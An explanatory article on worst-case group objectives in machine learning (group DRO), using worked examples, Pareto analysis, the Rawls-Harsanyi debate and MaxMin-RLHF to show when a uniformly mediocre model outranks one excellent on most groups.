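# When worst-case group objectives prefer a uniformly mediocre model to one that is excellent on most groups

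## Group losses, averages and worst cases

In machine learning, a worst-case group objective scores a model only by its loss on the group of data where it does worst. Developers use such objectives to train and compare models that must serve several populations, such as the patients of different hospitals or the speakers of different languages. The usual alternative, average loss, can hide a serious failure on a small group. A worst-case objective exposes that failure, but because it counts only the largest loss, it can rank a model that is mediocre on every group above one that is far better on nearly all of them and slightly worse on one. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on what the objective is for.

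### Group losses and the average

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's prediction fits the truth on one example, so lower is better. A group is a predefined part of the data, such as a demographic group, a language, a text domain, or a combination of a label and some other feature of the example. With m groups, the group loss R_i is the model's expected loss on a new example from group i. The definition uses new examples because a model can fit every training example in a group and still do badly on unseen ones.

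The average objective is a weighted mean of the group losses,

p_1 R_1 + p_2 R_2 + … + p_m R_m,

where the weights p_i are not negative and sum to one. If p_i is the share of group i in the data, the formula gives the ordinary expected loss over everyone, and standard training minimises an estimate of it. If every p_i equals 1/m, a small group counts as much as a large one. The two conventions can give very different pictures of the same model. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, open with an imagined hospital whose algorithm makes the right diagnosis for 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. Suppose that Red patients are 2% of the total. Accuracy weighted by group size is then 89.2%, and accuracy with equal weights is 70%.

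*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) contains a well-known example of good average performance with poor performance on one group. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to create a task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The background therefore predicted the label most of the time, though it had nothing to do with the bird, which researchers call a spurious correlation. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

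A standard image network trained on the average loss classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. On its worst group it got 60.0%, when random guessing would get 50%. The average could stay high because waterbirds on land made up only 56 training images, or 1.2% of the training set, so a model that misclassified all such birds would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The network had fitted the training images almost perfectly in every group, so the failure appeared only on new images.

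Larger models have not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. In one of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, models classify cars as city or country types, and in some of the eight groups both the background and a nearby object point to the wrong answer. A model with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, scored 31.2% on its worst UrbanCars group. That is well below chance, so the model must have been relying on the misleading cues. Another model, with 83.1% on ImageNet, scored 86.4% on its worst UrbanCars group. The ImageNet scores come from a different dataset and are not averages over the UrbanCars groups, but the two models show how little overall accuracy can reveal about the worst group. Across all the models, the rank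 correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet and 0.05 for the worst group of UrbanCars.

Besides backgrounds, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data as shortcuts.

### The worst case as a contest

The worst-case objective replaces the mean of the group losses with the largest one, max(R_1, …, R_m). Training a model to minimise it is called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO).

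Much of the theory works with a different-looking expression. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, write the problem as choosing the model that minimises

the maximum, over q in the simplex, of q_1 R_1 + q_2 R_2 + … + q_m R_m.

The group weights q_1 to q_m determine how much each group counts. They are non-negative and sum to one, and the simplex is the set of all weights that meet these conditions. The simplex is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three. It has one corner for each group, where that group has all the weight.

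The expression describes a contest in which one player picks a model to make the weighted sum small. An imagined adversary then looks at the group losses and picks the weights that make the sum as large as possible. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) call this adversary "nature" in *Agnostic Federated Learning*.

The adversary always has a best reply that puts all the weight on one group. The proof takes two lines:

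1. For any weights in the simplex, q_1 R_1 + … + q_m R_m ≤ (q_1 + … + q_m) × max R_i = max R_i.
2. Setting q_i = 1 for a group with the largest loss gives exactly max R_i.

No weighted average of the group losses can exceed the largest one, so an adversary who chooses the weights to maximize the average gets the maximum group loss. With three group losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, equal weights give 0.47, an even split between the last two groups gives 0.6, and all the weight on the last group gives 0.9. If two groups tie for the largest loss, the adversary can divide the weight between them, but this doesn't increase the average.

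This result concerns the reply to one fixed model. More than one group can shape the trained model, because as the model improves on its worst group, another group may become the worst, and the adversary's best reply then moves there. The model and the adversary often settle where several groups share the largest loss and the weight is spread over them. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the set of models is convex and compact, the worst-case solution also minimises an ordinary weighted average for some fixed weights. However, finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, which neural networks lack, suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points, the worst-case solution has a largest loss of 0.6, while minimising any fixed weighting of the two gives a model whose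 largest loss is 1.0.

### The uncertainty set

The designer chooses the set of group weights available to the adversary, called the uncertainty set, and robust objectives differ in which set they use. If the set is a single point, the objective is the average of the group losses with those weights. If it is the whole simplex, the objective is the largest group loss.

Restricting the adversary to a smaller set of weights that still includes equal weights gives a value between the average and the worst-case group loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and no weight above one half, the largest weighted average is 0.6, compared with 0.47 for equal weights and 0.9 for the full simplex. Enlarging the set never lowers the value, because the adversary keeps every option it had before.

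Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat the whole family together, allowing any convex subset of the simplex that contains equal weights. Requiring the set to be convex excludes no objectives. As Mohri and colleagues point out, the weighted sum is linear in the weights, so adding all the mixtures of a set's members does not change the maximum. With three groups, an adversary restricted to the corners of the triangle of weights can reach the same maximum as one who can choose any point in it.

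If the designer is worried that the population will change, the set contains the mixes of groups that the model might meet after deployment. Choosing the full simplex for the bird task then means preparing for a world in which every picture shows a waterbird on land. If the concern is fairness, the designer need not expect such a world, and the set reflects how far the designer will let one group's loss override the others.

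### Where the objective came from

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the worst-case idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimization, in which the decision-maker uses no probabilities but lists the values that an uncertain quantity could take and prepares for the worst of them. Researchers revived the approach in the late 1990s after long neglecting it. Preparing only for the worst value could be too conservative for practical use, so researchers turned to distributionally robust optimization, in which the decision-maker prepares for the worst probability distribution in a set. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues built such sets as neighbourhoods around a reference distribution, usually the observed data, which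 the user can shrink until only the reference remains.

Using groups is another way to keep the set of distributions realistic. Hu and colleagues used them in 2018 for changes in label frequency, and Oren and colleagues in 2019 for changes in the sources of text. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a general neighbourhood wide enough to cover real shifts also contains implausible distributions, and a model trained against those becomes overly pessimistic. Predefined groups let the designer specify the shifts that matter. Critics now call the group objective too pessimistic, although it was introduced partly to reduce pessimism.

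Mohri and colleagues reached the same objective in February 2019 from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices jointly train one central model. They question the assumption that the model will serve the same mix of devices that trained it. In their example, most of the training data comes from expensive phones, 70% of whose users are technical people, while most phones in the wider population belong to a market where that share is 5%. They argue that if the true mix is unknown, the model should do well under any mix. They present fairness as a second benefit, because low losses on other groups cannot hide a high loss on a protected group. They note that the method can reduce bias that training introduces, but not bias already in the data, such as salary records that reflect discrimination against women.

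Later in 2019 Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to neural networks large enough to fit all their training data. It needed strong regularization (limits on how closely the model fits) to help. Zhang and colleagues state together two complaints about average training that recur in this work. A model with a small average loss can have high error on a minority, and its performance can collapse when the test population differs from the training population. Liang and colleagues note that group DRO coincides with what economists would recognise as a Rawlsian rule, after the political philosopher John Rawls.

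The worst-case objective is still a common starting point. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) starts from it for hospital patients grouped by which tests they have had. It then replaces the raw losses, since a group's loss may be high simply because its tests provide little information.

### Two groups on a plane

With two groups, the difference between the objectives is easy to see on a plot. Each available model is a point, with its loss on group 1 on the horizontal axis and its loss on group 2 on the vertical axis, so points nearer the bottom left are better. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every group and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it. The Pareto optimal models form a front along the lower-left edge of the points, and moving along this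 front lowers one group's loss while raising the other's.

A small construction by Mohri and colleagues illustrates this with numbers. Every example has the same input, and its label is either 0 or 1. The label is always 1 in group 1 and is 1 half the time in group 2. The model can only output one probability p that the label is 1, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true label. Their proof uses the values 0.50 and 0.75 for p, and the same formulas give the other two rows.

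| p | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Average, equal weights | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.916 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 | 0.837 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.655 | 1.204 |

The model with p = 0.40 is worse on both groups than the model with p = 0.50, so it is not Pareto optimal. Every model with p of at least 0.50 is Pareto optimal, because raising p in that range lowers group 1's loss and raises group 2's. The equally weighted average loss is lowest at p = 0.75, and the largest group loss is lowest at p = 0.50.

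On the plane, models with the same equally weighted average lie on a straight line sloping down to the right. Minimising the average means sliding that line towards the origin until it just touches the cloud. Models with the same largest loss lie on the top and right-hand sides of a square with one corner at the origin, and minimising the largest loss means finding the smallest square that reaches the cloud. In the example, that square touches the cloud on the diagonal, where the two losses are equal.

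Minimising the largest group loss differs from equalising the losses, because the Pareto front may not reach the diagonal, where the losses are equal. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) illustrate a case where one group's labels are noisier, and that group has the higher loss even under the best attainable model for it. The worst-case solution is then at the end of the front nearest the diagonal. Equalising the losses would require making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, which they call "unnecessary harm".

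Minimizing the largest group loss does not guarantee Pareto optimality. It guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) defines to mean that no available model is strictly better on every group. Such a model would have a smaller largest loss. But models with losses (0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9) tie under the worst-case objective, although the second dominates the first. Any average that gives both groups some weight is lower for the second. Martinez and colleagues exclude dominated models by minimizing the largest loss only among Pareto optimal models.

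Such ties are easy to break, but the choice between p = 0.75 and p = 0.50 is harder because both models are Pareto optimal. Moving from the first to the second lowers the loss on group 2 by 0.144 and raises the loss on group 1 by 0.405.

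## How the maximum can rank the better-on-average model lower

In that exchange, group 1 loses nearly three times as much as group 2 gains, and the worst-case objective does not limit this ratio. With more groups, a tiny improvement on the worst group can outweigh large losses on all the others.

### Ten groups and three models

Suppose a developer must choose one of three models to serve ten groups of equal size. Model A has a loss of 0.30 on every group. Model B has a loss of 0.05 on nine groups and 0.32 on the tenth. Model C also has a loss of 0.05 on nine groups, but 0.80 on the tenth. Because the groups are equal in size, each model's average loss is the same whether the groups are weighted by size or equally.

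| Model | Loss on each of groups 1 to 9 | Loss on group 10 | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.125 |

The worst-case objective ranks A first, then B, then C, while the average ranks B first, then C, then A. Both rank B above C because B dominates C, so the rankings differ only in where they place A.

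Suppose the losses are error rates and each group has 1,000 people. Model A makes 3,000 mistakes, 300 in each group. Model B makes 770, of which 320 are in group 10. Choosing A over B prevents 20 mistakes in group 10 and adds 2,250 in the other nine groups. Choosing A over C adds the same 2,250 mistakes but prevents 500 in group 10, where C is wrong about four people in five.

A developer could reasonably reject C for failing group 10 and still want B. The worst-case score distinguishes the two, since B is 0.02 behind A and C is 0.50 behind. But a developer who picks the model with the lowest score chooses A over both.

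### The general inequality

The numbers in the example can be much more extreme without changing the ranking. Let model A have loss a on all m groups, and let model B have loss b on all groups but one and loss c on that one, with b < a < c. Then

largest loss of A = a < c = largest loss of B,

so the worst-case objective ranks A first. With equal weights, the averages are

average loss of A = a,

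average loss of B = b + (c − b)/m.

B has the lower average whenever (m − 1)(a − b) > c − a, that is, when the total gain across m − 1 groups exceeds the remaining group's loss. In the ten-group example, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 0.02.

The worst-case objective compares only a and c, so the ranking doesn't depend on b, which determines how much the other groups gain from B, or on m, which determines how many of them there are. It ranks A first whenever c > a, however small the difference, however large a − b is, and however many groups would gain. With 1,000 groups, a = 0.30, b = 0 and c = 0.3001, model B is perfect on 999 groups and worse than A by 0.0001 on the last one. Its average loss is about 0.0003, a thousandth of A's, but it still ranks second. B would rank first if c fell to 0.2999.

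Ranking models by their largest group loss uses only the order of the losses, so the sizes of the gains don't affect it. Applying any increasing function g, such as the square or the logarithm, to every group loss can stretch or shrink the gains, but the ranking stays the same because the largest transformed loss is g applied to the largest original loss. Such a transformation can, however, change the ranking by average loss. In the ten-group example, averaging the cubes of the losses gives 0.027 for A, 0.003 for B and 0.051 for C, which moves C from second place to last.

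### Strict preference and indifference

The worst-case objective has two separate defects here. It can rank the mediocre model strictly higher, as when A ranks above B. It also ranks two models equally whenever their largest losses are the same, regardless of their losses on the other groups.

The worst-case score depends only on the largest group loss. If model B's loss on the first nine groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31, its average loss would rise from 0.077 to 0.311, but its worst-case score would stay at 0.32. More generally, if losses cannot be negative and the largest of m group losses is M, their equally weighted average can be anywhere from M/m to M. With ten groups, two models with the same worst-case score can therefore have average losses that differ by a factor of ten.

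Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that, with more than two groups, many models can share the lowest achievable maximum group error but have very different errors on the other groups. One such model can have arbitrarily smaller errors than another on every group but the worst-off.

At the extreme, the objective gives every model about the same score. Soma and colleagues warn that a few outlier groups can make the objective trivial, and that this could happen when an algorithm generates the groups. If the labels of one such group were random noise, every available model might have a loss of about 0.9 on it. Every model's worst-case loss would then be about 0.9, however well it did on the other groups.

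When several models tie for the lowest maximum group error, a tie-breaking rule can choose between them. The method in *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) picks the one with the lowest overall error. The later paper on lexicographic fairness instead minimises the second-highest group error among the tied models, then the third-highest, and so on.

Neither rule changes a strict preference. Model A has a lower maximum than model B, so there is no tie to break and A wins under both rules. Measured losses rarely tie exactly, so strict preference by a small margin is the more common problem in practice.

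Small margins also make tie-breaking unstable. Diana and colleagues give an example with three groups and two classifiers. The first classifier has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the three groups, and the second has 0.5 + 2α, 0 and 0.5, where α is an arbitrarily small positive number. A developer can also mix them, using each for a random share of the cases. Only the first classifier, used alone, achieves the lowest possible maximum error of 0.5.

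Now suppose the developer estimates the lowest maximum from a finite sample and gets 0.5 + α. An even mixture of the two classifiers becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.5 + α, 0.25 and 0.25. Even a tiny α therefore changes which groups the model serves well, lowering the second-highest error from 0.5 to 0.25 and raising the lowest from 0 to 0.25.

### What the maximum cannot do

There is a limit to how badly the worst-case ranking can go wrong. As weak Pareto optimality implies, it never puts one model strictly above another that does better on every group. For any two models, the group that gains can also be identified. If A has a smaller largest loss than B, and j is the group on which B does worst, then

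R_j(A) ≤ largest loss of A < largest loss of B = R_j(B).

So A does better than B on group j by at least the difference between the two maxima. In the ten-group example, j is group 10 and the margin is 0.02.

This also limits when a uniformly mediocre model can rank first. Model A is a worst-case optimum only if every other available model has a loss of at least 0.30 on some group. A model with losses of 0.05 on nine groups and 0.29 on the tenth would move A to second place. Without a model whose largest loss is lower than A's, A remains optimal because the objective does not count its higher losses on groups where other models do better.

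### How training can produce a mediocre model

Models A, B and C were given in advance, but training searches a range of models and might find one better than A.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, consider a group whose examples were collected poorly, such as with bad cameras, so that its loss is systematically higher than the others. Group DRO then amounts to training for that group alone. It makes small gains on that group while performance on all the other groups gets far worse, falling to roughly the same level. The decline stops there because a group begins to affect the objective once its loss reaches the maximum.

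Zhang and colleagues construct an exact example of the effect. Each of the 16 groups is a coin that gives 1 with probability μ_i and 0 otherwise. The first coin is fair, with μ_1 = 0.5. The other fifteen have probabilities 0.86, 0.87 and so on up to 1. The model is a single number w between 0 and 1, used as the prediction for every coin. If a toss gives z, the loss is (w − z)².

A toss of coin i gives 1 with probability μ_i, for a loss of (1 − w)², and gives 0 with probability 1 − μ_i, for a loss of w². The group loss is therefore

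R_i(w) = μ_i(1 − w)² + (1 − μ_i)w² = w² − 2wμ_i + μ_i.

This is a parabola in w, lowest at w = μ_i. The best prediction is 0.5 for the fair coin and ranges from 0.86 to 1 for the others.

Finding the w with the smallest maximum is easier after rewriting the loss as w² + μ_i(1 − 2w), which is a straight line in μ_i. There are three cases:

1. If w is below 0.5, then 1 − 2w is positive and the coin with the largest μ_i has the largest loss. That coin has μ_i = 1, and its loss is (1 − w)², which is more than 0.25.
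2. If w is above 0.5, then 1 − 2w is negative and the fair coin has the largest loss. Its loss is w² − w + 0.5, which equals 0.25 + (w − 0.5)² and is again more than 0.25.
3. If w is exactly 0.5, the term with μ_i vanishes and all 16 losses equal 0.25.

Group DRO therefore chooses w = 0.5. Like model A, the resulting model has a mediocre loss that is identical across groups. A prediction of 0.5 misses by 0.5 whether the coin gives 0 or 1, so the model does as badly on the coin that always gives 1 as on the fair coin.

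The formula for R_i gives the losses for other predictions. For every w above 0.5, the fair coin's loss is also the largest loss.

| w | Loss on the fair coin | Average loss on the other fifteen | Average loss on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.51 | 0.2501 | 0.2415 | 0.2420 |
| 0.55 | 0.2525 | 0.2095 | 0.2122 |
| 0.80 | 0.3400 | 0.0820 | 0.0981 |
| 0.90 | 0.4100 | 0.0660 | 0.0875 |

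Zhang and colleagues compare w = 0.5, which minimises the single largest loss, with w = 0.8, which minimises the average of the five largest. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the fair coin's loss by 0.09 and lowers the average loss on the other fifteen groups by 0.168, for a total reduction of 2.52 across those groups. That is 28 times the increase in the fair coin's loss.

The worst-case objective is minimized at w = 0.5, and smaller increases from that point help the other groups even more relative to the harm to the fair coin. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + d, the fair coin's loss rises by d², while the average loss on the other fifteen falls by 0.86d − d². At d = 0.01, the fair coin's loss rises by 0.0001 and the others' average loss falls by 0.0085. The ratio of gain to harm grows without limit as d shrinks towards zero, because the fair coin's parabola is flat at w = 0.5 while the other fifteen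 curves slope down there.

The adversary puts all its weight on the fair coin, even though all 16 losses tie at the solution. For any fixed group weights, the w that minimises the weighted loss is the weighted average of the μ_i. Every μ_i except the fair coin's is larger than 0.5, so this average equals 0.5 only when the fair coin has all the weight. Group DRO therefore gives the same model here as training on the fair coin alone.

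The example is artificial because its model is a single number and one group was deliberately placed far from the rest. Zhang and colleagues consider group DRO effective when the groups' losses are of roughly the same order, and criticise it for groups whose losses differ widely. Still, the example shows that the defect can arise without a poor optimiser or a shortage of data, since the minimisation is exact and uses the true group losses.

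### Groups must compete for the same model

The fair coin can raise the loss on the other fifteen only because all 16 share one prediction. If each coin had its own prediction w_i, the best choice would be w_i = μ_i for every coin, with no trade-off between groups. The fair coin would still have a loss of 0.25, and the average loss on the others would fall to 0.063.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) states the condition for this in general form. Its groups are the distributions on which someone might test the model. The groups are aligned if one available model achieves the lowest possible loss on every group. That model minimises both the average, under any weights, and the maximum, because no other model has a lower loss on any group. The maximum therefore cannot rank a mediocre model strictly above it.

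Agarwal and Zhang note that alignment always holds in well-specified problems, where the available models include one that makes the best possible prediction for every input. A problem can fail to be well-specified either because the models are too simple or because the inputs leave out something that matters. In the coin example, the model has no input that identifies the coin it is predicting, so replacing w with a large neural network would not help.

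Słowik and Bottou give the example of a linear classifier used for a majority and a minority whose correct boundaries differ. Training on the average gives 97% accuracy on the majority and 58% on the minority. Training on the worst case gives 83% and 82%. The groups compete, since switching to the worst case lowers majority accuracy by 14 points and raises minority accuracy by 24.

But in this case the worst-case solution also raises the equally weighted average, from 77.5% to 82.5%. If groups were weighted by size, it would lower the average only if the majority made up more than about 63% of the population. When groups compete, the losses to other groups can outweigh the gain to the worst group, but how much each group gains or loses depends on the models available.

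Developers can sometimes remove the competition by training a separate model for each group. Diana and colleagues agree that this eliminates trade-offs between groups, and they give three reasons for wanting a single model all the same:

- Separate models require groups that do not overlap, whereas a person belongs to groups by race, gender and age at the same time.
- The system must know each person's group when it makes a prediction. This may be undesirable or illegal, and their earlier paper names credit and insurance as areas where the law forbids it.
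- A single model can use data from related groups to make up for a small sample from one group.

The shortage of data also affects large shared models. The bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues had little conflict between groups in its training losses, but it still did badly on new images from its worst group. A flexible model is certain to remove the conflict only if it is also best on new examples.

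If a model can make a separate prediction for each coin, the best set of predictions has a largest loss of 0.25, which comes from the fair coin. Predicting 0.5 for every coin has the same largest loss. The worst-case objective therefore no longer ranks the mediocre model above the excellent one, but it ranks them equally.

Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee for models trained on the worst case has the same weakness. Apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow, it bounds each group's loss by the lowest achievable maximum loss across groups. For the coin that always gives 1, the bound is 0.25, even though a loss of zero is possible.

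## When the worst-case ranking is the right one

The statistical case for the worst-case objective is that a bound that is loose for most groups can still be valuable to a developer who does not know which groups the model will serve. There is also a moral case, which applies even when the developer knows exactly who the users will be.

### A guarantee for every mix of groups

Suppose the loss on each group stays the same after deployment and only the groups' shares change. The model's average loss is then a weighted average of its group losses, with weights that nobody knows in advance. This average can never exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the deployment serves only the worst group.

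With model A, which has a loss of 0.30 on all ten groups, a developer can promise every customer an average loss of at most 0.30, whatever their mix of groups. With model B, which has a loss of 0.05 on nine groups and 0.32 on the tenth, the developer can promise at most 0.32. With model C, which has a loss of 0.80 on the tenth, the limit is 0.80. Choosing the model with the smallest maximum loss gives the strongest promise, and the developer doesn't need to forecast the mix. The promise covers only changes in the mix. If a hospital buys new scanners and the images from one group change, that group's loss may rise above the promised limit.

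The ceiling is the same however unlikely the mix that reaches it. To see which mixes favour A, let s be group 10's share of deployment. A's average loss is a = 0.30 for every s. The rival model has a loss of b on nine groups and c on group 10, so its average is

(1 − s)b + sc = b + s(c − b),

which is below a whenever

s < (a − b)/(c − b).

For B the break-even share is 0.25/0.27, or 92.6%. For C it is 0.25/0.75, or one third.

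| Group 10's share of deployment | Average loss of A | Average loss of B | Average loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.077 | 0.125 |
| 33.3% | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
| 92.6% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.744 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.800 |

Preferring A to B because the mix might shift therefore makes sense only if group 10 could plausibly make up more than 92.6% of people in a deployment. Even there, A's average loss is at most 0.02 lower than B's, while in a deployment without group 10 it is 0.25 higher. The argument for A is much stronger against C, because it is easy to imagine a clinic where group 10 makes up more than a third of the patients, and A's advantage there can reach 0.50.

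Uncertainty about s is not enough to favour A over B. Average loss is linear in s, so a developer who can put probabilities on the possible shares can compare the models using only the expected share. If shares of 10% and 100% are equally likely, the expected share is 55%, and the expected losses are about 0.20 for B and 0.46 for C.

A developer with no probabilities at all faces what philosophers call a decision under ignorance. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for such decisions, and they do not all rank A and B the same way. Suppose there are ten possible deployments, each serving a single group. Wald's maximin criterion compares the models' worst outcomes and favours A. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats the ten deployments as equally likely, which favours B. Savage's minimax regret criterion compares how far each model falls short, at most, of the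 best of the three models in any deployment. That shortfall is 0.02 for B, 0.25 for A and 0.50 for C, so B wins again. Hurwicz's criterion uses a weighted average of each model's best and worst outcomes, and A beats B only if the worst outcome gets more than 92.6% of the weight. Not knowing the mix is therefore a reason to prefer A to B only for someone who already accepts Wald's criterion or something very close to it.

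### Whether gains to others can compensate

The moral case starts from the idea that people in group 10 get nothing from other groups' accuracy. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denies that a larger total benefit to many people can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. His difference principle judges social institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them, and allows inequalities that improve those people's position. If a group's loss measures how well it fares, the principle favours A, because group 10 does slightly worse under B and the other groups' gains do not make up for it.

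Rawls argues for the principle by imagining a contract in which people choose the rules of their society from an "original position", without knowing their own wealth, class or talents. He has them choose by maximin, which means making the worst outcome as good as possible. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi keeps the contract but has each person assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which leads to the society with the highest average utility. Anyone with an equal chance of landing in each of the ten groups would therefore rank the models by average loss, with B first and A last.

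Harsanyi argues that following maximin amounts to acting as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. The break-even share here is 92.6%, so to choose A over B, a person in the original position would have to think their probability of ending up in group 10 was higher than that.

His moral objection is that maximin sets no limit on what others must give up. In one example, a society can spend a surplus on advanced mathematics teaching for an exceptionally talented person who loves the subject, or on training that would help a severely disabled person a little, perhaps to tie shoelaces. The difference principle requires the training. It would require a slight improvement for the worst-off person even if many others had to give up higher education. Choosing A over B makes the same kind of trade, preventing 20 mistakes in group 10 but adding 2,250 elsewhere.

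Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepts such results because he thinks that passing over the worst-off person to give others larger gains treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that withholding a resource from someone with no prior right to it does not treat them merely as a means. If it did, he adds, people who give up something important so that another can have something trivial would have a stronger complaint.

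Harsanyi wrote the critique in 1973, and Rawls replied before it appeared. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin "a macro not a micro principle" that does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients or a university should treat students. Harsanyi objects in a postscript that his own examples have nothing to do with scale. A country dividing medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same dilemma as the doctor, and Harsanyi asks at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change.

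Harsanyi is right that the number of people affected makes no difference, since multiplying every group by a million would leave the ratio of 2,250 to 20 unchanged. But Rawls's restriction also concerns the kind of decision. He meant the difference principle for the basic structure of society, the institutions that distribute rights, income and opportunities, and most classifiers have more in common with the doctor's choice. Under that restriction, the principle can't justify choosing A for those classifiers, so a developer who prefers A to B needs another argument. A national system that decides who receives public benefits comes closer to what Rawls had in mind.

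One such argument appeals to reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls's later defence takes an equal division of income and wealth as the benchmark from which everyone should gain. Suppose we treat A, with its equal losses, as the equal division. Moving to B then helps nine groups but leaves group 10 slightly below the benchmark, so group 10 has a complaint. It would have no complaint about a model with a loss of 0.29 on group 10. The analogy is imperfect because equal losses are not equal shares of a resource, and A may have reached equality by doing badly on nine groups that are easy to serve well.

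The fairness argument for A does not rely on anyone's attitude to risk, so showing that 92.6% is an absurd probability doesn't refute it. Rawls calls maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces Rawls's disagreement with Harsanyi to different moral ideals. On that account, Rawls's original position represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal view that aggregates everyone's utility.

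Model C is the harder case for Harsanyi. If harm is proportional to loss, his rule ranks C above A, although C is wrong about four in five people in group 10. He can avoid this result where harm grows faster than loss, as with a speech recogniser that becomes useless once it gets most words wrong. If harm is the loss raised to some power, average harm is lower under A than under C for any power above about 2.3, but lower under A than under B only for powers above about 36. Someone who cares about average welfare can therefore reject C on moderate assumptions about harm, but would need extraordinary ones to prefer A to B.

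### Preference training for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when users disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts the annotators' choices, and they then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model for each group of annotators and choose the language model π that maximises

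the minimum, over groups u, of F_u(π) − β KL(π, π_ref).

F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to π's responses. The KL term measures how far π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Apart from the penalty, this is the worst-case objective with −F_u(π) as the group loss.

When the annotators' groups are unknown, as they often are, the method alternates between matching each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices and refitting each reward model on the annotators matched to it. Once the reward models are fitted, each round of training identifies the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

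The case against averaging is that a single reward model learns a mixture of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the resulting language model falls short of the best one for a given group by at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The bound rises as the group shrinks, but only by about a quarter as the share falls from 20% to 1%.

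The MaxMin-RLHF experiments show a steeper decline. With GPT-4 simulating the annotators, a single reward model trained on two equal groups predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with that second reward model beat its starting version in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the win rates were 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority.

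These results support the method but don't test its most contested choice. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate with the majority was at most about one point below that of the best single-reward model, so no case resembled the choice between A and B. The researchers fitted MaxMin-RLHF's two reward models on an even split of users, so the closest comparison is the single reward model trained on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%.

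The method also makes two changes at once, separating the reward models and taking the minimum. Separation alone can help a lot. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) fitted separate reward models for clusters of 60 simulated raters, without a worst-case objective. Accuracy for the two worst-served groups rose from about 40% to 69% and 73%. They did not train a language model on these reward models.

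Taking the minimum requires the reward scales to be comparable. A reward model fitted to comparisons predicts choices from the difference between two rewards, so subtracting 5 from every reward in one group changes none of its predictions but can make that group look the worst served. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that when one reward is below the others for every response, the trained model depends largely on that reward. They put the rewards on a common scale before taking the minimum.

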